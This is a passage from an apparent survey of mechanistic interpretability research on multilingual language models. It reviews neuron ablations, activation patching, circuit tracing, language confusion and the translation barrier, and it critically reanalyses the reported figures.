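| None | 57.5 | 53.9 | | | |
| Random, understanding layers | 57.8 | 53.9 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Understanding layers | 56.5 | 46.0 | −1.0 | −7.9 | +6.9 |
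| Task-solving layers | 40.9 | 38.6 | −16.6 | −15.3 | −1.3 |
| Generation layers | 57.9 | 52.8 | +0.4 | −1.1 | +1.5 |

Disabling the task-solving layers damaged non-English reading almost twice as much as disabling the understanding layers. The label "understanding" is therefore based on the gap between English and the other languages, not on the size of the damage. The reasoning is that every language needs the task-solving layers, while only non-English input needs converting. This is sensible, but a gap could also appear because non-English reading is more fragile to begin with.

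In Mistral, the gap between the English and non-English drops separates the stages less clearly. Disabling the understanding layers lowered scores by 0.9 points in English and 7.3 in the other languages, a gap of 6.4. Disabling the task-solving layers lowered them by 3.9 and 8.6 points, still a gap of 4.7. By this measure, Mistral's middle layers also look partly like understanding layers.

The results behind the Vicuna average also differ widely between languages. Disabling the understanding layers lowered scores by 10.8 points in Chinese and 9.6 in German, but by only 3.3 in Spanish. In the Spanish case, English scores also fell by 1.4 points.

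### How the boundaries depend on Chinese reading

Zhao and colleagues chose their boundaries using the Chinese part of XQuAD. These are the changes for different numbers of understanding layers:

| Layers disabled | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, Chinese | Mistral, English | Mistral, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 | −0.2 | −1.6 | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| First 6 | +1.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −9.4 |
| First 8 | +0.2 | −10.6 | −3.8 | −11.7 |

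In Vicuna, nearly all the damage appears when layers 7 and 8 are added to those disabled. Most of the processing needed to read Chinese may happen in these two layers. Alternatively, the model may tolerate some damage to its early layers but fail once there is too much. Disabling only layers 7 and 8 would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such test. The comparison also stops at eight layers, so the results do not show where the understanding stage ends.

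The selection also inflates the main result. Chinese makes up a third of the non-English average in the reading test, and its score comes from the same questions used to choose the boundary. Averaging only German and Spanish reduces Vicuna's gap for the understanding layers from 6.9 to about 4.9 points. The effect remains, but choosing the boundary on one set of questions and testing it on another would give a fairer estimate.

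The boundary of the generation stage has even less support. Disabling Vicuna's last two, three or four layers lowered the Chinese score by 1.4, 1.0 and 0.9 points, respectively. Differences this small could easily be noise. A reading test with short answers is also poorly suited to finding the layers that generate Chinese.

Zhao and colleagues then assumed that the boundaries were stable by using the same ones for every language and task, so their ablations cannot test this assumption.

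### Reasoning, knowledge and generation

The remaining tests used MGSM for reasoning, X-CSQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) for knowledge, and XLSum for generation. For each one, the table shows the ablation that Zhao and colleagues treat as the best evidence for the stage, with the changes again recomputed from the baselines:

| Test | Neurons switched off | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, others | Mistral, English | Mistral, others |
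|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | All except task-solving attention | −1.4 | −5.3 | +0.2 | −8.0 |
| X-CSQA | Task-solving feed-forward | −0.3 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.4 |
| XLSum | Generation layers | 0.0 | −0.9 | +0.3 | −1.5 |

According to MWork, attention in the task-solving layers reasons in English. The experiment supports this only indirectly, by leaving those attention neurons on and disabling the rest. Performance on mathematics held up in English but fell in other languages. But a model that can no longer read a Chinese question will fail to solve it regardless of where the reasoning takes place. The direct test on MGSM would be to disable only the language-specific attention neurons in these layers, then only the feed-forward ones, and compare the results, but Zhao and colleagues disabled them only together.

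Switching off these neurons in Vicuna lowered the English score from 20.4% to 7.2% and the average for the other languages from 13.1% to 3.4%. English lost more points but a smaller share of its original score, 65% compared with 74%. Since Δ measures only the change in points, it can make a language with a low baseline look less affected than it is.

In Mistral, disabling random neurons in the task-solving layers lowered the English mathematics score from 46.0% to 39.2%, almost as much as disabling language-specific neurons, which lowered it to 38.2%. The difference was clearer in the other languages, where disabling random neurons lowered scores by 2.3 points and disabling language-specific ones lowered them by 7.9.

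**Knowledge.** The evidence for the proposed role of the feed-forward blocks is a drop of about two points when their neurons are disabled. Disabling attention neurons in the same layers lowered Vicuna's scores much more, by 24.1 points in English and 9.2 in the other languages.

When Zhao and colleagues disabled Vicuna's German attention neurons in these layers, its English score fell from 57.8% to 34.8%, while its German score barely changed, from 43.8% to 43.4%. These neurons are therefore not specific to German. The result is also hard to reconcile with MWork, because if the model answered German questions by reasoning in English, its German score should also have fallen.

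Switching off the language-specific neurons in the generation layers lowered non-English summarization scores by about 3% in Vicuna and 6% in Mistral, compared with about 99% when such neurons were switched off in all layers. So either most of what the models need to write in these languages lies in other layers, or those layers can compensate when only the last few are damaged.

These results also do not satisfy the selective-damage test, which requires early and late damage to have opposite effects on reading and writing. Late damage hurt reading less than early damage did, but Zhao and colleagues never ran the summarisation test with only the early layers disabled, because they considered the function of those layers already verified. Early damage might have hurt the summaries more than late damage did.

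### How specific the neurons are

Zhao and colleagues checked whether neurons shared with English caused the drops in other languages. They repeated the Mistral mathematics test but left on any neuron also on the English list. The other languages still lost 6.1 points, compared with 8.0 before, and English lost only 0.2. Shared neurons therefore explain only a small part of the drop. However, this check did not switch off the attention neurons in the task-solving layers, whose removal had greatly reduced English performance.

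Le and Li (2026) argue in *CRANE* that a neuron can be active for a language without being necessary for it. They tested Llama 2 7B in English on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark; in Chinese on C-Eval, a similar benchmark; and in Vietnamese on Belebele. Switching off the LAPE neurons for each language changed little. The Vietnamese score rose from 37.2% to 38.3%, whereas switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it to 36.0%.

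Their own method traces a prediction back through the network to find the neurons that contributed to it. Disabling the Vietnamese neurons it found lowered the Vietnamese score to 22.3%, but also lowered the English score from 45.8% to 35.2%. Since guessing on Belebele gives 25%, the model could probably no longer do the task in Vietnamese. For Chinese, disabling the neurons it found lowered the score by 1.6 points, less than the 3.1 points lost by disabling random neurons. Le and Li describe such neurons as language-selective but non-exclusive, which seems about right for Vietnamese.

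English is a special case. Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in Llama 2 70B, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language. Zhang and colleagues found that switching off English neurons hardly affected performance on mathematics problems in English. They suggest that most neurons used for English are shared with nearly all other languages and therefore count as general, as expected if English were a pivot.

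But some of this may come from the rule used to select neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* also found that LAPE's English neurons had no measurable effect in Llama 3.1 8B. However, patching the English neurons selected by its own method raised the prediction error on English Wikipedia text by 1.47, which makes the correct token about a quarter as likely on average. Most of these neurons had negative average activations on English text, so a rule that selects neurons by their activations above zero would miss them. The models may have more English-specific neurons than the earlier counts suggested.

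### Using the neurons to improve transfer

If a few neurons carry a model's ability in Hindi, increasing their activations might improve its Hindi. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, using Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo (12 billion parameters). They trained the models on English examples of a task and tested them in other languages. During testing, they replaced the activations of the target language's neurons with fixed values, such as each neuron's average on Wikipedia text in that language.

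One task was XNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The largest gain in any setting was 0.6 points, and most settings lowered the score. On XQuAD, a few scores improved noticeably. One setting raised exact matches in Chinese from 56% to 61% but lowered Vietnamese by two points and Hindi by four. With LAPE neurons, the same kind of overwriting reduced Chinese exact matches from 56% to 10%. Mondal and colleagues suggest that the neurons also carry information about the task and that overwriting destroys it. Fine-tuning the neurons did not help either, although Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning PLND neurons did.

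These results do not refute MWork. Mondal and colleagues chose feed-forward neurons with LAPE and with their own method, and never tested PLND or attention neurons. The two methods selected largely different neurons, so a failure with either set is little evidence about a third set. Setting neurons to fixed values is also a crude intervention, because a neuron that normally varies from word to word then makes the same contribution at every position.

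*Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* suggests that shared neurons might succeed where language-specific ones had failed. Its method, BridgeX-ICL, finds the neurons that are most often active in both the source and the target language. It then looks for a third language whose neurons behave most similarly in the middle layers, and prompts the model to use that language as a bridge. For example, it might prompt the model to translate an Indonesian word into Hebrew through Spanish. The candidate bridge languages were English and five other European languages.

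Over 15 language pairs and two models, the paper reports average gains of about six points in word translation and five in reading comprehension over a prompt with no bridge. Most of the gain seems to come from having a bridge at all. Among the 12 pairs that did not include English, the word-translation gains average:

| | Bridge chosen from neurons | Always English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.8 points | 8.9 points |
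| Mistral 7B | 4.1 points | 5.0 points |

In Llama 3, the method selected English for nine of these 12 pairs anyway. The method also does not alter any neurons, so its success cannot show that the shared neurons carry out the transfer. At most, it shows that their activity contains some information about which bridge language to use.

### Producing a language and solving a task

A lower score on a task can also mean that the model no longer writes in the right language. In their mathematics tests, Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if both the number and the language were right, so a model that solved the problem but replied in English would have failed.

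Several results suggest that language neurons matter more for producing a language than for solving tasks in it. Tang and colleagues raised the activity of Indonesian neurons in Llama 2 70B to their usual level for Indonesian text. The share of answers written in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%, but GPT-4's rating of the content rose only from 4.16 to 4.28 out of 10. Similarly, disabling the late transfer neurons found by Tezuka and Inoue sometimes produced a sensible answer in the wrong language.

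The experiments by Mondal and colleagues also fit this pattern, although they draw a different conclusion. They report that setting language neurons to zero made the models worse at predicting text but did little harm to task performance. This is true for XNLI, which only requires choosing one of three labels. Zeroing LAPE neurons in Llama 3.1 lowered XNLI scores by at most 1.5 points. But on XQuAD, which requires an answer in the target language, it lowered exact matches from 41% to 32% in Vietnamese, from 38% to 23% in Hindi and from 56% to 33% in Chinese. Zeroing the neurons chosen by their other method had almost no effect on XQuAD, so the pattern may be particular to LAPE.

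There is some contrary evidence. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tested Llama 3.1 8B on Belebele, where the model only has to choose an answer. Patching its language-specific neurons lowered its score by an average of 4.9 points in the target language and hardly at all in the others. The intact model scored 47.0%, so the drop was about a fifth of its advantage over guessing. At least some of these neurons must therefore help the model understand the language. The drop was larger on MGSM, at 9.4 points, perhaps partly because the model has to write out a solution.

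The published stage tests used the same language for the question and the answer. An experiment that varied the two languages independently could separate reading from writing.

Researchers can also start from a task and look for neurons that matter for it in any language. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) used English prompts to find 3,000 neurons for each of several types of fact in a 7-billion-parameter model. Switching off the neurons for one type lowered accuracy on facts of that type in nearly all of the five other languages tested. The paper takes this as support for the idea that models translate into English internally, but a language-neutral space would produce the same result.

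## Transplanting internal states to separate content from language

When switching off neurons makes a model answer wrongly, the error rarely shows what the model has lost. Activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another, is more specific because the new output shows whether that state supplied a concept, a language or both.

### Swapping the concept and the language

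Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran Llama 2 7B on pairs of word-translation prompts, each with five solved examples. In their illustration, the donor prompt asks for "book" to be translated from German into Italian, and the recipient prompt asks for "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the donor's state at the last token into the recipient, one layer at a time. Over 200 such pairs, the most likely answer changed twice:

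- **Layers 0–11:** 柠檬, "lemon" in Chinese. The patch had no effect.
- **Layers 12–16:** *limone*, "lemon" in Italian.
- **From about layer 16:** *libro*, "book" in Italian.

*Limone* is the informative result, because neither prompt asks for it. The patch had changed the language and left the concept alone.

To get the opposite combination, "book" in Chinese, they patched the last token of the word to be translated, replacing its state at a chosen layer and every later layer. This worked as long as the replacement started by layer 15. The concept and the output language can therefore change independently.

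This order fits poorly with a staged account, in which the output language comes last, because here the output language reached the final position before the concept did. But what arrives at layer 12 is more like an instruction to answer in Italian than an Italian word, so the late layers could still determine the wording.

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, patched factual statements in the same way, always from an English donor. When the donor is "France's capital is" and the recipient is the Spanish for "The official language of France is", a patch in the middle layers often produces *París*, so the state carries the relation "capital of" but not yet a language. When the recipient is the Spanish for "The capital of Germany is", a patch somewhat later produces the English "Berlin" rather than the Spanish *Berlín*, so by then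 the state carries the relation and the language but not the answer. Both decoder-only models they tested, XGLM 7.5B and EuroLLM 9B, showed this order. In mT5, which has a separate encoder, relation and language appeared at about the same depth.

Dumas and colleagues describe this order as the opposite of their own. In a translation prompt, however, the output language is part of the task, much like the relation in a factual question. In both studies, the language reaches the final position before the answer's content does.

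### Averaging a concept over languages

Independent changes do not prove that languages share their concepts. A model could still store "book" separately for each language and have a translation mechanism for every pair. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept over several languages. Suppose that each state is the sum of a concept part and a language part. The average over k languages is then

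(1/k) Σ z(book, l) = z(book) + (1/k) Σ z(l)

Averaging keeps the concept at full strength while mixing the language-specific parts. If each language instead had its own unrelated vector for "book", averaging five of them would leave each at a fifth of its strength, and translation should get worse.

The donor prompts translated from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the recipient prompt translated from French into Chinese. Transplanting the average of the donors' internal states gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability than transplanting the state from a single prompt. Averaging over prompts with different examples but the same two languages did not help in this way, so the mix of languages seems to matter. The gain from mixing languages also appeared in other models, including Llama 2 70B and the more multilingual Aya 23 8B.

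One of the five averaged states came from the Chinese word, the answer the model was supposed to give. A second experiment avoids this problem. Dumas and colleagues inserted averaged states into a prompt asking for a dictionary definition, and Llama 2 7B wrote definitions about as good as those it gave for the word itself. None of the averaged states used for the English definitions came from an English prompt.

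This is strong evidence against separate concepts for each language, but it does not show that the shared space is neutral between languages. If the model had converted all five words into the English "book", or only leaned moderately towards English, the five states would share that bias and averaging them would preserve it. The test also used only simple nouns for things one can draw. Dumas and colleagues note that they did not try words with no ready equivalent in other languages, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods.

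### What the layer of a switch means

Patching a single position cannot show that Llama 2 computes the output language at layer 12 and the concept at layer 16. The last token receives information from earlier tokens through attention, and those tokens may have held it for many layers. In the lemon example, the concept was available at the source word before it reached the end of the prompt.

Later layers can also undo a patch. If the model reads the output language from the prompt at layer 3 and again at layer 11, a patch at layer 5 will have no lasting effect, because layer 11 restores the original language. Patching would then switch the output language only from layer 12 onward, even though the language had been present since layer 3. The layer where the switch appears is therefore closer to where the model stops collecting the information than to where it first has it.

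### English, then content, then the target language

*Language Defaults Before Content* used patching to repair failures. The researchers took sentences that Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer Google model, translates well in one direction and badly in another. It might translate a sentence well from Hindi into English, for example, but badly from Kashmiri. They copied the last state of the successful prompt into the failing one, at one layer at a time and only before the first output token. They did this for 22 pairs of directions, with four kinds of donor:

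- **Matched:** the state from the successful run on the same sentence.
- **Shuffled:** the state from a successful run on a different sentence.
- **Mean:** the average over all successful runs, rescaled to a normal length.
- **Mean difference:** the average successful state minus the average failing one, added to the recipient's own state as a steering vector.

Only the matched donor contains the content of the sentence being translated. If all four donors have the same effect, the effect cannot come from that content.

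In six of the pairs, the successful run translated into English and the failing one into another language. The table shows how much each donor raised the output's overlap with the correct English translation, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Donor | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Before layer 15, transplanting a state from any donor produced a gain of less than two points. At layer 16, a state from the wrong sentence worked exactly as well as one from the right sentence, so the transplants supplied English but no information about the sentence.

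Content began to transfer one layer later, at layer 17. In seven other pairs, both runs had the same target language, so a patch could improve only the content. At that layer, the matched donor raised the score by 1.79 points, while the shuffled donor, which came from the wrong sentence, lowered it by 2.35. The gain is small, but the drop is what one would expect if the state had begun to carry content.

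The researchers also applied patching to Belebele questions that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it stayed near chance, at 0.26 and 0.24. This is the clearest jump in the study, but the test cannot show whether English came first, because the answer is a single letter that doesn't belong to any language. The patch may also have transferred the chosen letter rather than an understanding of the passage.

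Most target languages other than English took effect only at layers 22–24, and less reliably than English. Patching switched at most 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, 12% from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. With English as the new language, the figure was 68–94%.

English took effect about eight layers earlier than most other languages, which is better evidence that English is a default than the switch to English. The switch doesn't show this by itself, because the donor prompts had asked for English. But the early group also included other widely used Latin-script languages, so "English default" may be too narrow a name. This pattern could also explain why Italian took effect so early in the experiment by Dumas and colleagues.

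The order was the same in two other models:

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| English takes effect | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content takes effect | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific target language takes effect | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Belebele at the last layer, matched donor | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| Belebele at the last layer, shuffled donor | 27% | 25% | 23% |

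The boundary between the first two steps is less clear in Llama. The effect of English built up over layers 10 to 13, and by layer 13 the matched donor was already slightly ahead of the shuffled one. English also arrives earlier in Llama, at 41% of the model's depth compared with 56% in Qwen. The results therefore support a fixed order of steps more strongly than stable boundaries between them.

The row for the specific target language has the weakest support, because it comes from the Nynorsk–Swedish and Ukrainian–Russian pairs, where few outputs switched language. The method may partly explain this, because after the first token the model still reads a prompt that names the original language and contains five examples in it. A Nynorsk translation that starts with a Swedish word can easily continue in Nynorsk.

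In Gemma, 50 sparse autoencoder features accounted for 91–95% of the difference between the average states for two related languages at layers 24–25, yet changing those features did not switch the language. For English, by contrast, 50 features captured only about half of the relevant direction at layers 15–16. Editing selected features left at most 5% of outputs in English, although patching the whole state worked well. A language can therefore be easy to read from a state that does not control it, which is a reason to distrust stage boundaries drawn from readable features alone.

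### Tracing the opposite of "small"

Patching a whole state moves everything in it at once, whereas circuit tracing tries to follow the separate parts. Researchers train a **cross-layer transcoder**, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Researchers then use these features to draw an **attribution graph**, a diagram of which features contributed to other features and to the answer.

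Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. In all three resulting graphs, features for "small" and for antonyms led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language of the text. Of 27 features in the parts labelled multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to appear in all three simplified graphs.

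Lindsey and colleagues then changed one part at a time in the model itself:

- **The operation.** Replacing the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt produced a synonym of "small" in each language.
- **The word.** Replacing the features for small size with features for heat, again from English, produced the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- **The language.** Replacing the language features in the first few layers produced the same answer in a different language.

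These edits show more than a similarity between hidden states, because components taken from an English prompt performed the same function in French and Chinese. However, the synonym features had to be six times as active as they were in the prompt they came from.

English still had a special role. The shared features for largeness often acted more directly on the English word, while output in other languages depended more on features specific to one word in one language. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual, with English as the default output. This is close to the biased-space reading, although part of the bias lies in the connections from the shared features to the output rather than in the features themselves.

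The example is favourable, since Lindsey and colleagues say that they publish successes and that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The graphs also do not explain the model's attention patterns. In the French example, the antonym features seem to influence the answer by changing where the model attends, so the graph misses one of the most important steps.

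### Does language information bypass the middle layers?

If early layers identify the language and late layers use it, the middle layers may play no part, since the residual stream could carry the information past them. Harrasse and colleagues report evidence for such a route in their small multilingual models. They found a few late-layer features that are active on at least half of all tokens in one language, and used graphs to trace this activity back to early features and the embeddings.

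Late features influence the output language. When Harrasse and colleagues set one language's late features to zero and added another's, the word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking of predictions, though making it the top prediction usually took further changes. This intervention shows how the late features affect the output, but not where their information comes from.

The evidence for the route itself comes from the graphs, and the tool is biased towards direct connections. A transcoder feature in layer 1 can write straight to layer 11, so the graph may show a single step where the real model's middle layers copy or strengthen the signal. Early features that indicate the output language were also missing for many prompts.

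Other results make a bypass plausible. The language edit in Claude 3.5 Haiku changed early features and left the operation and the word intact. Holmström and colleagues could still identify the language almost perfectly at the layer where languages seemed most mixed. Language information therefore survives the middle of a model, but these results don't show whether the middle blocks use it. A direct test, which neither tracing study reports, would hide the language component from the middle attention and feed-forward blocks while leaving it in the residual stream. If the model still answered in the right language, the middle blocks could not have been needed to pass that information on.

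Translation may also differ from the "small" example. In that example, the answer is in the same language as the surrounding text, so a few nearby tokens are enough to identify the language. In a translation prompt, the model has to infer the target language from a label or from examples, which may take more layers.

### Word order before words

If the late layers turn a finished thought into French, they should also arrange it in French order. *Separating Syntax from Language* tested this with phrases whose order differs between languages. French puts most colour adjectives after the noun (*voiture verte*, "car green"), while Dutch puts them before it. The recipient prompt asks for "I saw the green car" in French and stops before the noun. The donor asks for "I saw the red chair" in Dutch and stops before the adjective. In Llama 3 8B, the next word changed in three steps:

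| Patched layer | Next word | Word order | Language | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | *voiture* ("car") | French | French | green car |
| From 14 | *verte* ("green") | Dutch | French | green car |
| From 17 | *groene* ("green") | Dutch | Dutch | green car |
| From 19 | *rode* ("red") | Dutch | Dutch | red chair |

The logit lens gave a similar result. When Llama 3 translated "the red apple" from German into French, its middle layers showed the English word "apple", because French puts the noun before the adjective. When it translated from French into German, they showed "red". The word was in English both times, but it already followed the target language's word order. A model that composed an English phrase internally and translated it at the end should have started with "red" in both cases.

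The paper reports this sequence in eight of nine combinations of model and sentence type. In the ninth, the effects of word order and language peaked at the same layer. Three of the eight are weak evidence because they come from mGPT, where patching word order alone raised the relevant probability by at most two percentage points. The average gain in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse was 5 to 10 points.

What appears first may also be less than full word order, since the model could simply be choosing which source word to translate next. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, much of the effect came from a single attention head, which fits this explanation because attention heads select which positions to read from. The experiments did not test case endings or links between distant words, and the model may well handle these in later layers. But it makes at least one grammatical decision before it switches to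 the output language.

### Attention, feed-forward blocks and two-step questions

The neuron ablations by Zhao and colleagues did not settle the MWork claim that attention does the reasoning and feed-forward blocks supply the knowledge. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) examined both attention and feed-forward blocks with questions that need two facts, such as "What is the capital of Rod Laver's country?" The model has to identify Laver's country as Australia and then its capital as Canberra.

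They asked such questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, using only items where Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen 2.5 72B could supply each of the two facts separately. They then patched the output of either the attention or the feed-forward block at the end of a prompt in one language into a prompt in another. The effect of patching feed-forward blocks rose and fell across the layers in nearly the same way for all 20 language combinations, while the effect of patching attention differed between combinations.

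This is roughly the opposite of what one would expect if attention always reasoned in English. The evidence is indirect, though, because the curves measure only how much the predictions changed, and two patches can cause equally large changes while carrying different information.

Kim and colleagues next searched for attention heads that carry the intermediate answer, here Australia, towards the final one. They ranked all 5,120 heads in each model by importance for this step. In Llama, 191 heads were in the top 10% for all five languages, more than a third of each language's list. In Qwen, 175 heads were in the top 13% for all five. After further filtering, 70 shared heads remained in Llama and 42 in Qwen. Disabling them damaged the models' two-step answers 39 to 89 times as much as disabling random heads in the same layers.

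The paper also reports separate groups of heads for each language other than English, with almost no overlap, and describes them as language-specific circuits. However, the method made overlap unlikely. It removed the shared heads before looking for language-specific ones, and its filters then cut the Korean group in Llama from 204 heads to 8. Groups this small would rarely overlap even if the heads had been chosen at random. The paper also reports the damage from disabling each group only in that group's own language, so it does not show whether other languages were affected.

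Kim and colleagues also doubled the output of the shared heads on questions that a model had answered correctly in English but not in another language. This recovered 37–52% of the failures in Llama and 12–35% in Qwen, compared with averages of about 10% and 5% for random heads. In these cases, the model had the facts but did not combine them. According to Kim and colleagues, *Bridging the Language Gap* by Sun, Huang and colleagues gives a related diagnosis, that attention in lower-resource languages fails to pass information to neurons that all languages share.

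Retrieving a single fact does not fit the division either. Fierro and colleagues checked which blocks add the answer to the final position. In English, it was mostly the attention blocks, as in earlier work on GPT-2. In most other languages, the feed-forward blocks of XGLM and EuroLLM often added an answer that no earlier attention block had supplied. So the feed-forward blocks, which MWork treats as a store of knowledge, also help add the answer, to an extent that depends on the language.

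## How late layers produce the output language and where this fails

By the last quarter of the layers, the state at the end of a prompt usually contains the content of the answer and some indication of its language. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, *Language Defaults Before Content* found that specific target languages took effect at about layer 24 of 32. The remaining layers have to make a word in that language the most likely next token.

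Under softmax, the ratio between two words' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores:

p(fleur) / p(flower) = e^(z(fleur) − z(flower))

Ignoring the final rescaling, a block that adds a vector v to the state changes the score of *fleur* minus the score of "flower" by v · (u(fleur) − u(flower)), where u(t) is the output vector of token t. In the earlier toy example, "flower" led *fleur* by 2 until a later layer raised the score of *fleur* by 4. Late layers can therefore produce *fleur* by raising the scores of French words in general, without erasing the concept and rebuilding it in French, provided that *fleur* already scores higher than the other French words.

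This step can fail in two ways. If the push towards French is too weak, "flower" still ranks above *fleur*, and the model gives the right content in English. If the push is strong enough but another French word ranks above *fleur*, the model answers in French with the wrong content. A wrong French word can also come from a mistake in earlier layers, so researchers can attribute the error to the conversion only if they show that the model had the right content beforehand.

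### Right content in the wrong language

Chatbots sometimes switch to English in the middle of an answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) introduced the term "confusion point" for the position of the first token in the wrong language. In one test, Cohere's Command R wrote 100 tokens in reply to each of 15 Chinese prompts. Nine of the 1,500 positions were confusion points, but English appeared in five of the 15 replies. Switches typically happened where the model had spread its probability over many candidate tokens.

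Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3 8B, which is much more prone to this. On average over 15 languages, only 36.5% of its replies had every line in the right language. The figure was 73% for Spanish and 8% for Hindi. They replaced the token at each confusion point, where the reply switches to the wrong language, with the token that a multilingually tuned version of the model would have written. This raised the average to 68.9%. The conversion of a single token can therefore decide the language of much of the later text, since every token the model writes becomes part of its input.

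Nie and colleagues also applied a tuned lens just before the switch. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers in both successful and failed cases. In the last few layers, target-language tokens overtook them only in the successful cases. The difference at the very end was guaranteed because the researchers had sorted the cases by output language, so the informative result is the earlier English lead in both groups.

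In a further experiment, they switched off the 100 feed-forward units whose importance at confusion points had dropped most after multilingual tuning. The share of lines in the right language rose from 35.7% to 77.8% on average over 14 languages, though it reached only 40.3% in Korean. Accuracy on XNLI fell by 1.5 points. Most of the important units were in the last layers, but the method favours late layers because it scores each unit only by its direct effect on the next token, not by its effect through later blocks.

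Removing units can fix the output language, which suggests that the right word was often available but scored lower than one in the wrong language. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) found the same in Qwen3 8B. It examined confusion points, defined broadly as positions where a token in another language is among the candidates. That token ranked first 56.7% of the time, but a token in the right language was among the top three 99.3% of the time.

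These experiments measured which language the replies were in but not whether their content was right. The clearest examples of right content in the wrong language are still the sensible English and Chinese replies that Tezuka and Inoue got when they switched off Type-2 transfer neurons.

### The translation barrier

*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines how often wrong answers result from failed conversion into the output language, using a task that requires little problem-solving. Aya 23 8B and Llama 3.1 8B translated single words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 target languages. The words covered 400 concepts, divided equally among nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Google Translate supplied the acceptable translations, including synonyms.

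Every layer was read with the logit lens, and an intermediate answer was accepted if it matched a listed translation in any language except the source language. In one case, the model was translating the Hindi word for "animal" into Turkish, and the fifth-to-last layer gave 동물lar, the Korean word for "animal" with a Turkish plural ending. Such mixtures arise because the lens reads each new token after the model has already written the earlier ones in its final output.

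For each word x, the translation loss is

TL(x) = max over ℓ < L of M′(x, ℓ) − M(x)

where L is the last layer, M(x) is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and M′(x, ℓ) is 1 if the answer at layer ℓ is correct in any accepted language. Adding up TL over all words and dividing by the number of wrong final answers gives the share of failures due to translation. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 words right in some middle layer but only 40 of them right at the end. Then 30 of its 60 failures, or 50%, are translation failures.

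In both Aya and Llama, more than 91% of the correct final answers had also appeared earlier in a language other than the target. The target language stayed rare among correct intermediate answers until roughly the last four layers. Its share rose most in one of the last four layers in Aya and one of the last three in Llama. This rise comes several layers after the point where patching changes the output language in Llama 3.1 8B, so a language seems to affect the output well before its words become readable.

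Before the switch, English accounted for 48.5% of the correct intermediate answers in Llama and 30.7% in Aya. Most of the rest were in other widely used languages, and the mix of languages was similar whatever the target language. This fits a shared space biased towards English better than a detour through English words. The exact percentages are less reliable, because a language with many listed synonyms has more chances to match. Russian had 12.9 acceptable words per concept on average, while Chinese had one.

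These are the average shares of failures due to translation:

| Source language | Aya 23 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Telugu | 17.5% | 52.1% |

Aya reached a correct intermediate answer for only 25.3% of Telugu words, so most of its failures came before conversion, and its low figure for Telugu does not mean that it converts well. English is also a special case as a target because the model has little left to convert. Excluding English targets and Telugu sources, translation caused more than half of the failures for every language pair in Aya and for 90% of pairs in Llama.

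The amount of training data in the target language made a large difference to final accuracy. For German, Italian and Portuguese, both intermediate and final accuracy were high, and a larger share of the remaining errors came from task-solving. For targets such as Nepali, Tamil and Swahili, intermediate accuracy stayed high when the source was Spanish or Hindi, but final accuracy dropped sharply. From Spanish into Marathi, translation accounted for 91.1% of Llama's failures.

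However, the word lists probably exaggerate this contrast. An intermediate answer can match a word in any of 35 languages at any layer, while the final answer has to match the list for one language. Those lists are much shorter for languages with less data, with 1.1 words per concept in Nepali and 2.3 in Marathi, compared with 9.8 in German. A correct Nepali synonym will therefore often count as a translation failure. The highest share in Aya, 82.3%, was for Spanish to Catalan. This is surprising for such closely related languages, but the Catalan list has only 1.4 words per concept. Bafna and colleagues had people check the synonym lists for Turkish and Polish, but neither of those lists is short.

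The two stages are also not fully independent. If task-solving ignored the target language, intermediate accuracy should be the same for every target. In Aya, it was 32.9 points higher for Spanish to English than for Spanish to Amharic. With Hindi as the source, it differed by 12 points even between English and Japanese, both of which Aya officially supports. Bafna and colleagues call this entanglement, though some of the difference may come from counting target-language matches as intermediate successes.

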